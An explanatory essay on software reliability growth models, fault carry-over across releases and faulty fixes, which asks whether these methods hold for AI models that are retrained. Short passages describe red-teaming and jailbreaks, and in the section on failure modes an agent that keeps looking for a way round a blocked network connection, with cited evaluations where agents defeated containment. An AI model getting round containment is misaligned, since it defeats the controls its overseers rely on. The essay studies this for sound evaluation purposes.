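# Retraining, capability gains and the assumption of a stable fault population in AI models

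## How software engineers estimate undiscovered faults, and what retraining changes

A software reliability growth model is a statistical model that estimates how many faults remain in a program, or how often it will fail in future, from the history of failures that testers have found and programmers have fixed. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) traces the field to work by Jelinski and Moranda, Shooman, and Coutinho in the early 1970s. Companies use the models to decide when to stop testing and ship, and how much customer support to plan for. The estimates depend on the assumption that a fault stays in the program until someone removes it. This is roughly true of ordinary code but may be false for an AI model that its developer keeps retraining, because retraining can remove, add or change many failures at once, including ones that nobody has found.

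### Estimating faults that nobody has found

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures and faults, both of which are commonly called "bugs". A failure is an observed occasion on which a system does something it should not. A fault is the lasting cause in the system that produces failures on certain inputs. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook of software reliability engineering, Lyu writes that engineers can usually identify and remove a fault, but that for some faults, such as timing faults in distributed systems, the cause remains a hypothesis. One fault can produce thousands of failures, so engineers count distinct faults and discard repeat reports. A system's fault population is the set of all faults in it at a given time, found and unfound.

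The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 is a simple example of a growth model:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the number of faults that testers are expected to have found by time t, a is the total number of faults expected in the program, and b sets how fast testers find the ones that remain. The formula follows from a single assumption, that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still there. Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2015) write this as dm/dt = b(a − m) in *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective*. If programmers fix each fault as it turns up, fewer remain, so testers find them more slowly and the curve flattens out towards a.

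If a program has a = 100 faults and b = 0.1 per week, then after ten weeks testers have found m(10) = 100 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 63 faults, and about 37 remain.

In practice the engineer doesn't know that a is 100 and has to infer it from how quickly the rate of discovery falls. At the start of testing, testers find faults at a rate of 10 a week. By week ten, with 37 faults left, the rate is 0.1 × 37, or 3.7 a week. A plot of the rate against the number of faults already found is a straight line that reaches zero at 100 faults. Real data scatter around the line, so engineers fit the curve statistically. Kumar and colleagues give a fit to failure data from a real-time command and control system, with a = 143.32 and b = 0.1246 per hour of processor time. On those figures, testers would have found about 102 faults after ten hours of processor time, with about 41 left.

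The last step is subtraction. Wood (1996) explains in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, a technical report from the computer maker Tandem, that subtracting the number of faults found so far from the total gives the number left, which is an upper limit on the number of distinct failures customers could encounter.

Subtracting 63 from 100 is valid only if both numbers refer to the same collection of faults. The 37 undiscovered faults must be the same 37 tomorrow as today, and a fix must remove one fault and leave the rest unchanged. The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, the earliest of this kind, assumes both conditions. It starts from a fixed number of faults and, as Sommerville (2008) points out in *Reliability growth models*, treats every repair as correct.

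Engineers know that these conditions hold only approximately. Repairs sometimes create new faults, which is the main reason the National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) says the models have "at best, limited use" for prediction. *An SRGM Considering Mutual Fault Dependency* (Haque and Ahmad, 2021) adds that a repair sometimes removes other, future faults with no extra effort. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) discusses the difficulty of applying the models to programs that developers change daily or weekly.

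The method is defensible, if at all, because most repairs are small. Wood concedes that all the models assume the code doesn't change during testing, that every repair violates this assumption, and that engineers treat the effect as small enough to ignore. That seems fair for a twenty-line repair to a million-line program, since nearly all of the program stays the same, and presumably so do nearly all of its undiscovered faults.

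### How developers build and attack a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, describes how developers arrive at them in stages.

In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One complete pass through this stage is called a pretraining run, and it produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.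 Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, is part of post-training. Developers can also continue fine-tuning a large model after release to keep it up to date without paying for pretraining again.

A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, and testers run each test on a checkpoint. A version is a checkpoint that someone releases or tests under its own name or date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some systems also have filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

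Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a system to make it fail. A red-team finding is an input or method, discovered this way, that makes a given checkpoint fail. A common kind is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should have led it to refuse. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), red-teaming now ranges from experts working by hand to largely automated attacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary benchmarking. Testers often report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a specified judge counts as successful.

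That rate depends on more than the model's weights. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also lists the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. The National Research Council describes conventional software as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result every time. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a jailbreak that works on one attempt may fail on the next. A "found" fault is therefore often a prompt that works some fraction of the time.

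Even so, developers tend to handle findings much as programmers handle bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning each discovered attack into an automated test that every new deployment must pass. Rerunning findings from one version on another is called replay. The guide also warns that a system that passes at launch may fail after a model upgrade, and tells developers to keep attacking the system.

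AI developers have borrowed software engineers' methods of tracking faults, along with an assumption behind them. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of maintaining AI systems presupposes a finite stock of errors that will all turn up eventually. They want developers to repair whole groups of related errors instead of single ones. With 1,000 failing scenarios in 50 groups, their formulas give an average of about 7,500 rounds of repair if developers fix one scenario at a time and every fix works, because the last few scenarios take so long to show up. Repairing whole groups takes an average of about 450 rounds, even if each repair works only half the time.

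That is a strong case for working on groups, provided the groups are real. But in both calculations, the set of failing scenarios only shrinks. The paper explicitly assumes no "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities during new training, and calls its results optimistic for that reason. So even this critique of the bug backlog assumes a stable fault population.

### Why a weight update comes without a list of what it left alone

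Version control software records which lines of a program a programmer changes. This record narrows the search for new faults, though it does not prove that everything else behaves as before. For example, a change to the routine that formats dates is unlikely to alter a tax calculation, and an engineer can check whether the calculation uses that routine.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) starts from this comparison because AI developers lack an equivalent. A developer who fine-tunes a model can subtract the old weights from the new to get a complete list of changes, perhaps billions of numbers long, but no entry corresponds to a behaviour. Much the same weights contribute to answers about tax, chemistry and poetry, so an engineer cannot identify the part that handles chemistry and say that it hasn't changed.

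Researchers are working on a substitute called model diffing, which compares two models' internal representations or outputs to find differences that nobody thought to test for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is needed because standard evaluations measure only what their designers had in mind and so miss unexpected shifts between revisions. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for changes in the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which can shift even when the finished answers look the same. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing could have flagged the "overly sycophantic" behaviour in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, though they offer this only as a hypothetical. In a synthetic test with differences they had planted themselves, their method found more of them than earlier methods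 did, but generally raised more false alarms.

These tools are useful for finding changes, but the subtraction requires grounds for thinking that the behaviours nobody examined did not change. Those grounds are harder to establish, and a method that recovers most differences cannot provide them. Outsiders are in a worse position still. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that providers do not always publish a changelog when they update the models they host, so a customer may not know that the weights have changed.

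Reliability engineers who work on AI are aware of the problem. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) still include growth models among their methods and treat retraining as a repair. They also warn that evidence stops being valid when the model, its data or its tools change, and they list growth models that account for the model version as a direction for research.

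In the meantime, engineers can more easily track a failure rate. Pan and colleagues analyse disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, in California road tests of self-driving cars between December 2017 and November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell over time at Cruise and Pony AI but showed no clear trend at Waymo and Zoox. The calculation does not account for which software a car was running, so it does not require any fault to persist from one update to the next. For the same reason, it gives no estimate of how many faults remain, and a falling average gives little assurance about a rare failure that has not happened yet.

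### Three ways the assumption can fail

Suppose the earlier program with 100 faults is an AI model that its developer retrains in week ten. Retraining removes 15 of the 37 unfound faults and creates 30 new ones, leaving 52. The testers' log still lists 63 found faults and the fitted total is still 100, so their estimate of the unfound faults remains 37. They could not detect the error from the log until they tested the new checkpoint.

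Faults can vanish without anyone fixing them, as those 15 did. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with the same training data and the same safety training, and found that a fresh pretraining run was enough to change which jailbreaks work. A developer who replays old attacks on a new model and sees them fail may therefore conclude that the weakness was fixed, when it has only moved to prompts that nobody has tried.

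Faults can also appear when the developer has added no feature that would explain them. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives a small, harmless example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku models, which were tested on whether they keep the short tests that Python programmers write inside their documentation. Haiku 3 kept all of the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A replay suite built from Haiku 3's failures would have missed this fault because Haiku 3 didn't have it. Someone who upgraded straight from Haiku 3 to Haiku 4.5 would never have known it existed.

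The remaining possibility is that a model's dispositions stay the same but become harmful as its capabilities grow. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the system can yet do harm by it. For example, an agent (a model that can use software tools) might look for a way round whenever it meets a blocked network connection. If it never gets through, testers see some wasted effort and may well record no failure. A successor with the same habit and better hacking skills could break out. Pan and colleagues cite recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents defeated nominal containment or reached real systems, with ordinary safeguards weakened or turned off.

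In a faint parallel from conventional software, Wood remarks that a piece of code may not have been defective until other parts of the program changed. With AI models, the change is a general gain in capability, which developers seek deliberately and which could turn many dispositions into faults at once. Replaying old prompts is a poor way to detect these faults, because both versions of the model may make the same attempt, and a judge that scores only the attempt would rate them equally.

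### What would have to stay the same

Developers have a practical reason to want old findings to count, because otherwise they must repeat all the testing for each new version. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs on one prompt in a hundred, 299 independent prompts without a failure are enough to keep the risk of false certification below five percent. If the harm occurs on one prompt in ten thousand, about 30,000 are needed.

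*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) takes the strictest view, that findings apply reliably only to the specific model instances researchers tested, and even only to the specific executions. A growth model fitted across several versions would have to assume nearly the opposite, that one fault population persists through all of them. It is an open question whether red-team findings can be added up across model versions, and what would have to stay the same to justify doing so.

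Evidence about one version counts as evidence about another only if something stays the same between them. There are at least seven candidates for this unit of continuity.

| Candidate unit | What would link the two versions |
|---|---|
| The single prompt | The same input makes both versions fail. |
| The attack method | The same way of building prompts works on both, even where individual prompts stop working. |
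| The class of weakness | Both give way to the same general kind of pressure, though the methods that exploit it differ. |
| The pretraining run | Both descend from one base model. |
| The training recipe | The developer used the same data and procedure for both but ran the training afresh. |
| The system | The same filters, tools and permissions surround both models. |
| The developer's process | The same organisation looks for failures and repairs them in the same way, so its track record counts. |

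More than one of the candidates can be right, and a class of weakness might persist after every prompt that first revealed it has stopped working. The candidates also differ in how much work they take to check. A tester can rerun a prompt in seconds but learns little about undiscovered faults. Researchers have to train and compare many models to find out whether a shared pretraining run or recipe preserves faults.

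## Four releases of Tandem software: counting faults carried from one release to the next

Ordinary software also changes from version to version, and reliability engineers usually assume that undiscovered faults stay in the old code and turn up in the next release, along with new ones. Much of the published work on this idea uses one small dataset, which Alan Wood of Tandem Computers gathered from four releases of the company's software over about four years up to 1996.

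### What Tandem recorded

Tandem's customers needed their computers to work continuously, so the company tested each major release for several months before shipping it. For each week of testing, Wood recorded the processor time used and the number of distinct faults found. Wood left out minor faults, because testers seldom reported them, and discarded duplicate reports and false alarms, which made up 30 to 40 percent of the total. To keep Tandem's figures confidential, Wood rescaled the data so that release 1 had exactly 100 faults and 10,000 hours of testing. The 42 faults in release 4 are therefore 42 percent of the number in release 1.

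Wood then fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to each release, subtracted the faults already found from the estimated total, and counted how many more turned up in the first year of use.

| Release | Weeks of testing | Hours of processor time | Faults found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,000 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 19 | 10,272 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
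| 3 | 12 | 5,053 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 19 | 11,305 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 together | | | 181 | 33 | 28 |

The predictions for releases 1, 3 and 4 were very close, but the prediction for release 2 was eight times too high. Wood attributes this error to release 2 being a preliminary version that very few customers used, so most of its remaining faults had little chance to cause a failure. Release 3 was nearly the same program with some added functions and better performance, and its testing began before testing of release 2 had ended. Wood therefore treated the two as a single release with code added partway through testing.

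Because new code arrived during testing, Wood used a two-stage model, with one curve fitted to the faults found before the new code and another to those found afterwards. Wood then estimated how quickly testers would have found the early faults if the new code had been there from the start. With more faults in the program, they would have found the same number sooner, so the method shortens the early test times. A single curve fitted to the adjusted data gave an estimated total of 214 faults. Testers had found 181, leaving an estimated 33, and 28 turned up in the first year.

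### How much adjustment the predictions needed

Wood admits that "no single methodology" produced these results, and that each release needed some change to the data or the technique. For release 4, Wood added test hours from groups that were working on other products but reporting many of the faults. Wood argues that the changes didn't rely on hindsight, because the differences between releases were already evident during testing. That is plausible for the extra hours in release 4 but harder to accept for releases 2 and 3, because Wood also writes that Tandem looked into the details of release 2 after the model had greatly overestimated its remaining faults, and nobody could have known about the overestimate until the release had been in use for some time.

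The choice of curve also mattered greatly. Wood tried nine growth models on release 1. By the end of testing, their estimates of the total number of faults ranged from 102 to 462, and 134 were eventually found. The Goel–Okumoto model gave 133, and Wood preferred it partly because it came so close. An engineer choosing a model before the field results came in could have predicted anywhere from 2 to 362 remaining faults.

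Even with the right curve, the estimates were very uncertain. Wood says that the width of a 90 percent confidence interval was often more than twice the predicted number of remaining faults. For release 4, the most credible of the statistical methods put the total between 51 and 106. Testers had found 42, implying that between 9 and 64 faults remained. The estimates also took time to settle. In release 3, the estimated total fell from 163 to 84 over the last five weekly readings.

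Wood tested predictions by comparing estimates made from test data with the faults that turned up later, but these predictions were about a release that had already been built. The one time Wood had to deal with a substantial change to the code, the standard model failed and needed replacing.

### Deriving the carry-over term

Kapur, Tandon and Kaur (2010), in *Multi up-gradation software reliability model*, proposed a general way to account for both the faults that new features bring into a program and those remaining from earlier releases. Anand, Verma and Aggarwal (2018), in *2-Dimensional Multi-Release Software Reliability Modeling considering Fault Reduction Factor under Imperfect Debugging*, wrote out the equations for four releases.

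Let a1 be the total number of faults in release 1, and let F1(t) be the share of them that testers have found by time t. The number found is then

m1(t) = a1·F1(t)

In the Goel–Okumoto model, F1(t) is 1 − e^(−b1·t), but the argument works for any curve that rises from 0 towards 1.

The company ships release 1 at time t1. By then testers have found a share F1(t1) of its a1 faults. The number left in the program, called the carry-over term, is a1(1 − F1(t1)).

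Programmers now write new features for release 2 and introduce a2 new faults as they do so. If the old code is still in the program, the faults that await the testers are the new ones plus the leftovers:

a2 + a1(1 − F1(t1))

Testing of release 2 begins at t1, so the time spent on it is t − t1. Its testers may work at a different speed from those on release 1, so they have their own curve, F2. Multiplying the number of faults present by the share found gives

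m2(t) = [a2 + a1(1 − F1(t1))]·F2(t − t1)

Suppose release 1 has 100 faults and testers find 90 percent of them before it ships, leaving 10. If the new features in release 2 add 40 more, its testers have 50 faults to find. If they also find 90 percent, 5 are left. On average, one of those 5 dates from release 1 and the other 4 came in with release 2.

The equation multiplies both old and new faults by F2, which is right only if they are equally easy to find. That is doubtful. The ten leftover faults escaped one round of testing, probably because they are harder to trigger than the ninety that testers found. Wood similarly points out that programmers have already repaired the faults that the old test suites would reveal. If the leftover faults are harder to find, they will make up a growing share of those that remain, and the equation will underestimate how long they last.

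The equation also assumes that every fault left in release 1 is still there when testing of release 2 begins, but customers may report some of them first. For Tandem's release 1, Wood predicted that 33 faults remained, and 34 turned up in the first year, not counting any found in the next major round of testing. If the prediction was right, almost none were left for release 2's testers to find.

The next pair of releases suggests the opposite. Wood's curve for release 2 alone gave a total of 184 faults, and the two-stage curve gave 214 for releases 2 and 3 together. If both totals are right, release 3 added about 30 faults, so at least half of the 61 that its testers found had already been in release 2. Those faults had remained in the software because there were few customers to find them first. This is the best sign of carry-over in the Tandem data, but it depends on the difference between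 two uncertain estimates.

### Leftovers from the last release or from all of them

A third release raises the question of how far back to count. The equations that Anand, Verma and Aggarwal attribute to Kapur and colleagues include leftovers from every earlier release. By the time testing of release 3 begins, a fault from release 1 has survived two rounds of testing, so its term contains both of the shares that testers missed:

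a3 + a2(1 − F2(t2 − t1)) + a1(1 − F1(t1))(1 − F2(t2 − t1))

Here t2 is the time when release 2 ships. If release 3 adds another 40 faults, the total in the example is 40 + 4 + 1 = 45.

Other models count only the faults left over from the release immediately before. In *Optimal Scheduling Policy for a Multi-upgraded Software System under Fuzzy Environment*, Anand, Das and colleagues (2019) explain that researchers moved to this simpler form because faults from older releases made little difference to the results. Their version drops the last term and gives 44.

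The simplification is harmless when testing is thorough, but otherwise the omitted faults accumulate. If each release adds 100 new faults and testers find only half of the faults present, the full equation gives about 188 faults at the start of testing release 4, while the shorter one gives 150. The other 38 are still in the software, but the shorter equation leaves them out.

It is easy to miscount the faults carried over between releases. Anand, Verma and Aggarwal also present their own model, which carries over faults from the previous release only. To calculate how many faults are left from release 2, their printed formula takes the number of new faults in that release and subtracts all the faults its testers found, including old ones. In the example, this gives 40 − 45, or minus 5 faults.

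Bibyan, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-release software model based on testing coverage incorporating random effect (SDE)*, and Singh, Bhati and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Formulation of Fault Severity Based Multi Release SRGM*, still carry over faults left over from all earlier releases. The 2017 paper also divides faults into simple, hard and complex ones, and lets a simple fault that survives one release become hard or complex in the next. This is a sensible response to the objection that leftover faults are harder to find, but it makes the equation for release 4 more than a dozen lines long and requires estimating many more quantities from the same few weeks of data.

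### Why a good fit says little about carry-over

At least seven papers on multi-release models test their equations on Wood's four releases, partly because few other data sets are available. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, observe that most organisations keep their fault data secret and that the public data sets tend to be small and old. They add that the public data often doesn't make clear how many faults remained when recording stopped. Wood's first-year figures are therefore valuable as a check on the estimated totals.

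The refits mostly leave out faults carried from one release to the next. Four groups, including Wood, estimated the total number of faults in release 1 from the same weekly record. *Modeling Software Multi Up-Gradations with Error Generation and Fault Severity* (Verma, Parihar and Das, 2018) gives the fourth estimate. The table also gives R², which measures how closely a curve fits the data, where 1 is a perfect fit.

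| Fit to release 1 | Estimated total | Left over after the 100 found | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 101.1 | about 1 | 0.994 |
| Anand, Verma and Aggarwal | 106.9 | about 7 | 0.989 |
| Wood | 133 | 33 | not reported |
| Verma and colleagues | 141.6 | about 42 | 0.980 |

A close match to the weekly fault counts doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the faults testers have missed. All the reported fits are excellent, yet the estimated number of faults to carry into release 2 ranges from 1 to 42. The curve with the highest R² gives a total of 101, although Tandem eventually found 134. Some of the spread arises because the models treat faults created by repairs differently. Allowing for these faults raises Anand, Verma and Aggarwal's total to about 129, and would raise Verma and colleagues' total further above 134.

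Bibyan and colleagues treat the number of faults found in testing as the "actual" number in each release (100, 120, 60 and 42), and they count their model's close estimates of these totals in its favour. But if release 1 had only the 100 faults that testers found, no faults were left to carry into release 2, so the carry-over term is zero.

Fitting the data for release 2 doesn't help either, because the new faults and the leftovers appear in the basic equation only as a sum. Ten old faults and 40 new ones produce exactly the same curve as no old faults and 50 new ones. We can therefore estimate at most the total from the weekly counts, and the split has to come from the estimate for release 1, which varies as widely as the table shows.

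Tandem's records don't show whether a fault was new or left over from an earlier release, because its engineers logged each fault against the release in which they found it. Wood explains that it was very difficult to work out when a programmer had made a given mistake. Another problem is that in the equations, testing of release 3 begins when testing of release 2 ends, but at Tandem the two overlapped for the last three weeks of release 2 testing.

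The model of Singh and colleagues had too many parameters to estimate from the 12 weekly counts for release 3, so they added data points, each set to 37.92, the average of the cumulative counts. These points could not be real counts for later weeks, because testers had already found 61 faults by week 12 and a cumulative count cannot fall. The resulting R² of 0.998 therefore provides little information about Tandem's software.

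Pradhan, Kumar and Kumar (2025), in *Multi release software reliability modelling incorporating fault generation in detection process*, fitted a multi-release equation to two data sets, even though each came from a single 17-week period of testing. For the first, in which testers found 144 faults, they estimate that about 148 faults were left over from a previous release and 6 were initially in the new code. The data contain only weekly totals of faults found and corrected, so the division between old and new faults comes entirely from the shape of the curve. They discuss the results as predictive performance, but they judge performance by how well the model fits the data used to fit it. Anand, Das and colleagues likewise take a close fit to four releases of a different product as a sign of "prediction capacity".

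How well a growth model fits data is a separate question from how well it predicts, and Ullah, Morisio and Vetro’ assessed both for eight models on fifty data sets. None of the Tandem refits described here predicted a later release without using data from that release. The equation makes such a prediction hard, because a forecast for release 2 requires a value for a2, the number of new faults, before anyone has tested the new code.

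Other researchers have come closer to a forecast. In *Software reliability measurement and modeling for multiple releases of commercial software*, Tian and Lu (1993) studied four consecutive releases of a large IBM product. They ranked models by how accurately they predicted failures across different data sets, and explored ways of extrapolating to later releases. In *Estimation of Parameters for S-shaped Software Reliability Growth Models*, Gerasimov used failure data from earlier releases to choose a model's parameters, because a new release yields too little data until it has been tested for a long time. Kim and colleagues generated artificial discovery curves from standard growth models, selected those that resembled a project's early results, and trained a neural network on them to predict the project's later results. On 60 real data sets, this improved accuracy by up to 23.3 percent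 over the traditional models.

These methods assume that fault discovery follows a similar pattern from one release or project to another, which can be true even if every old fault has gone. Their success would be evidence that the developer's process, or the general habits of software testing, had carried over, but it would not show that 10 particular faults had survived from release 1.

Carry-over would be simple enough to test directly. Before testing release 2, engineers would estimate how many faults remained from release 1. They would then use version control records to trace each fault found in release 2 to the code that caused it. In the worked example, testers who find 90 percent of the faults should find about nine in code that dates from release 1.

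### What keeps the old faults in place

The case for the carry-over term therefore rests mostly on the code itself, and the statistics add little to it. Singh and colleagues point out that an upgrade changes only selected parts of a program. If an undiscovered fault is in a routine that nobody has changed, the faulty lines are still there in the next release. An engineer can confirm that the routine is unchanged by comparing the two versions.

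This also shows where the term should fail. If programmers rewrite the routine, they may remove the fault without ever having known about it. One could allow for this by adding a number r, the share of leftover faults that lie in retained code:

a2 + r·a1(1 − F1(t1))

The models above in effect set r to 1. If programmers had replaced the code that contained half of the ten leftover faults, r would be 0.5 and release 2 would have 45 faults instead of 50. For conventional software, an engineer can roughly estimate r from the share of old code that remains, although a retained line can behave differently when the code around it changes.

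Tandem's releases support treating retained code as a unit of continuity, more because of how programs are built than because of how well the curves fit. They offer less support for treating the developer's process that way, because Wood had to adjust the method from one release to the next even though the same company tested all four.

The filters, tools and permission checks around an AI model are ordinary code, and they can pass unchanged from one version of the product to the next. The carry-over term applies to faults in that code just as it did at Tandem. It is therefore reasonable to treat the system as the same one across versions when counting those faults, but not when counting faults in the model's weights.

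No weight corresponds to a single behaviour, so nobody can determine r for the weights by comparing two files. A shared pretraining run is the closest equivalent to retained code, but a small change to the weights may cause a large change in behaviour. Replaying old findings would estimate r for the faults that testers already know about. Developers often train specifically against those faults, so undiscovered ones may survive at quite a different rate.

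## Operating-system fixes that created new bugs

The carry-over term is the number of faults expected in a release because testers missed them in the previous one. Its basic form leaves out the faults that programmers create while repairing old ones. Operating systems are a good place to look for these new faults because they are large and old, and their maintainers keep detailed records of each change.

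### How often a fix turns out to be wrong

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined three open-source operating systems (Linux, OpenSolaris and FreeBSD) and a commercial one developed over 12 years. They sampled fixes for bugs found after release and looked for fixes that were themselves wrong. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent were incorrect and had affected users. The true share is probably higher, because fixes with unnoticed mistakes would have been counted as correct. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

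The error rate depends on the kind of bug. Yin and colleagues found that 39 percent of fixes to concurrency bugs were incorrect. These bugs occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. In a data race, for example, two parts use the same data at once. A programmer can add a lock that makes one part wait, but if each part ends up waiting for the other, both stop for good, which is called a deadlock. According to the blog post, fixes to data races can easily cause deadlocks or expose other hidden bugs.

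Yin and colleagues also found that 27 percent of the incorrect fixes came from programmers who had never touched the affected files before. According to the blog post, this means that unfamiliarity with the code raises the risk of a mistake. That is likely, but the figure alone doesn't establish it. If such programmers also wrote 27 percent of the correct fixes, they would be no more error-prone than anyone else.

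These percentages count as "incorrect" both fixes that leave the old bug partly in place and fixes that create another, so they don't measure the rate of new faults. For new faults alone, the blog post quotes an estimate by Capers Jones that roughly 7 percent of repairs contain a new defect, and that the share has exceeded 20 percent in very complex, badly structured programs.

### Fixes that fail and fixes that add a fault

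*Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) defined two measures that distinguish an incomplete fix from one that creates new bugs. The coverage of a fix is the extent to which it correctly handles the inputs that trigger the bug. Its disruption is the set of other inputs that the program handles incorrectly because of the fix. An ideal fix has full coverage and no disruption.

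They illustrate this with Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript code. Rhino lacked a feature that lets programmers specify what should happen when their code calls a method that doesn't exist. The first fix added the feature but excluded one mode, and its author admitted in a comment to having no idea what to do there. The second fix handled every input that had triggered the bug, but it failed the regression tests, which check that existing features still work. The third fix worked. It was less than 100 lines long, but the three attempts took three months.

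Gu and colleagues remark that programmers usually test a fix by rerunning the input that revealed the bug, and often move on if no error occurs. The first Rhino fix passed its original test case but was still wrong. An AI developer who replays one old jailbreak after an update is doing much the same check, which tests coverage for only one input and doesn't test disruption.

A Linux security episode in May 2026 involved both kinds of bad fix. Maintainers had just patched Dirty Frag, a group of flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, said the patch for one of the flaws "accidentally activated" another of the same class (Help Net Security, *Fragnesia*). In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Bonaccorso (2026) quotes Kim's warning that the first patch proposed for the new flaw missed other routes to the same attack. Bonaccorso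 adds that another variant came up during review of the second version, and that a third was already out.

Kim's word "activated" suggests that the mistake was already in the code but did no harm until the patch. If so, the patch still added a fault, even though nobody wrote a new faulty line. An engineer who looked for new faults only among the changed lines could miss it.

Most of these mistakes come from small edits. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 flawed security fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Eleven fixed only part of the original problem, and the other 15 either repaired it wrongly or introduced a new one. The average fix changed two or three files and added 33 lines. In one, the programmer set the same variable twice and left the one next to it unset, which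 leaked data from memory, and nobody noticed for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues found their cases by searching bug databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the cases are examples of how fixes go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Chains of regression bugs in Linux

A regression bug is one in which a code change breaks a feature that used to work. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) linked 1,579 regression bugs from 57 versions of Linux to the recorded changes that had caused or fixed them. Of the 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (about 4 percent) also introduced another. Those 60 changes produced 100 overlapping chains, in which the fix for one bug causes the next.

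One chain of bugs began with a crash on computers with certain Intel graphics chipsets. The fix restricted the driver to valid entries in a memory table, but the new code failed to detect the table's size on another chipset. The fix for that bug caused a third, and fixing all three took 290 days. The driver's main developer, Daniel Vetter, wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

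The 4 percent figure is closer to a rate of new faults than Yin and colleagues' figures are, but it is a minimum. It includes only regressions that someone reported and the researchers could trace to a particular fix. A new security hole that breaks no feature would not appear in it.

In 83 of the 100 chains, all the bugs were in a single subsystem, such as power management. In 68 chains, new bugs surfaced in a later major version than the first bug. Xiao and colleagues attribute many of these bugs to a lack of tests, since programmers cannot try a driver on every machine that will use it.

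### How growth models allow for bad fixes

Yamada points out in *Software Reliability Modeling Research and Its Brief History in My Career* that most growth models assume perfect debugging, in which programmers remove every fault that testers detect and add none. "Imperfect debugging" models relax this assumption. Some allow for fixes that fail, and others for fixes that add faults.

Yamada describes a model of fixes that can fail, in which each attempt removes a fault with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The expected number of attempts per fault is then 1/p, so at p = 0.8 programmers need an average of 125 attempts to clear 100 faults.

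For fixes that add faults, suppose that each fix removes one fault and creates β new ones on average. The total falls by 1 − β per fix, so clearing a faults takes

a/(1 − β)

fixes. With 100 faults and β = 0.2, the first 100 fixes create 20 new faults, fixing those creates 4 more, and so on, until the total reaches 125.

Both processes take 125 fixes, so an engineer cannot tell which one is happening from the amount of repair work. But the program only ever had 100 faults in the first case, while in the second it had 125, including 25 that testers could not have found at the start because they didn't exist yet.

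If 7 percent of repairs are bad, as Jones found, and each bad repair adds one fault, removing 100 faults takes about 108 fixes. The number of fixes rises steeply as β, the average number of faults each fix adds, approaches 1. It is 200 at β = 0.5 and 1,000 at β = 0.9. At β = 1, fixes add as many faults as they remove on average, so the expected total stays at 100. Above 1, the expected total grows with each fix.

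Growth models usually express fault introduction as a function of time. A standard version is Yamada's linear model, which AL-Saati (2020), in *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models*, gives as

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))(1 − α/b) + αat

As in the Goel–Okumoto model, m(t) is the number of faults that testers are expected to have found by time t, a is the number present at the start, and b is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. The new quantity, α, is the rate at which programmers introduce faults, as a share of a. The total number of faults ever present therefore grows as a(1 + αt). Testers still find faults in proportion to the number remaining, so

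dm/dt = b[a(1 + αt) − m]

and solving this from m(0) = 0 gives the formula. Setting α to zero gives back the Goel–Okumoto curve.

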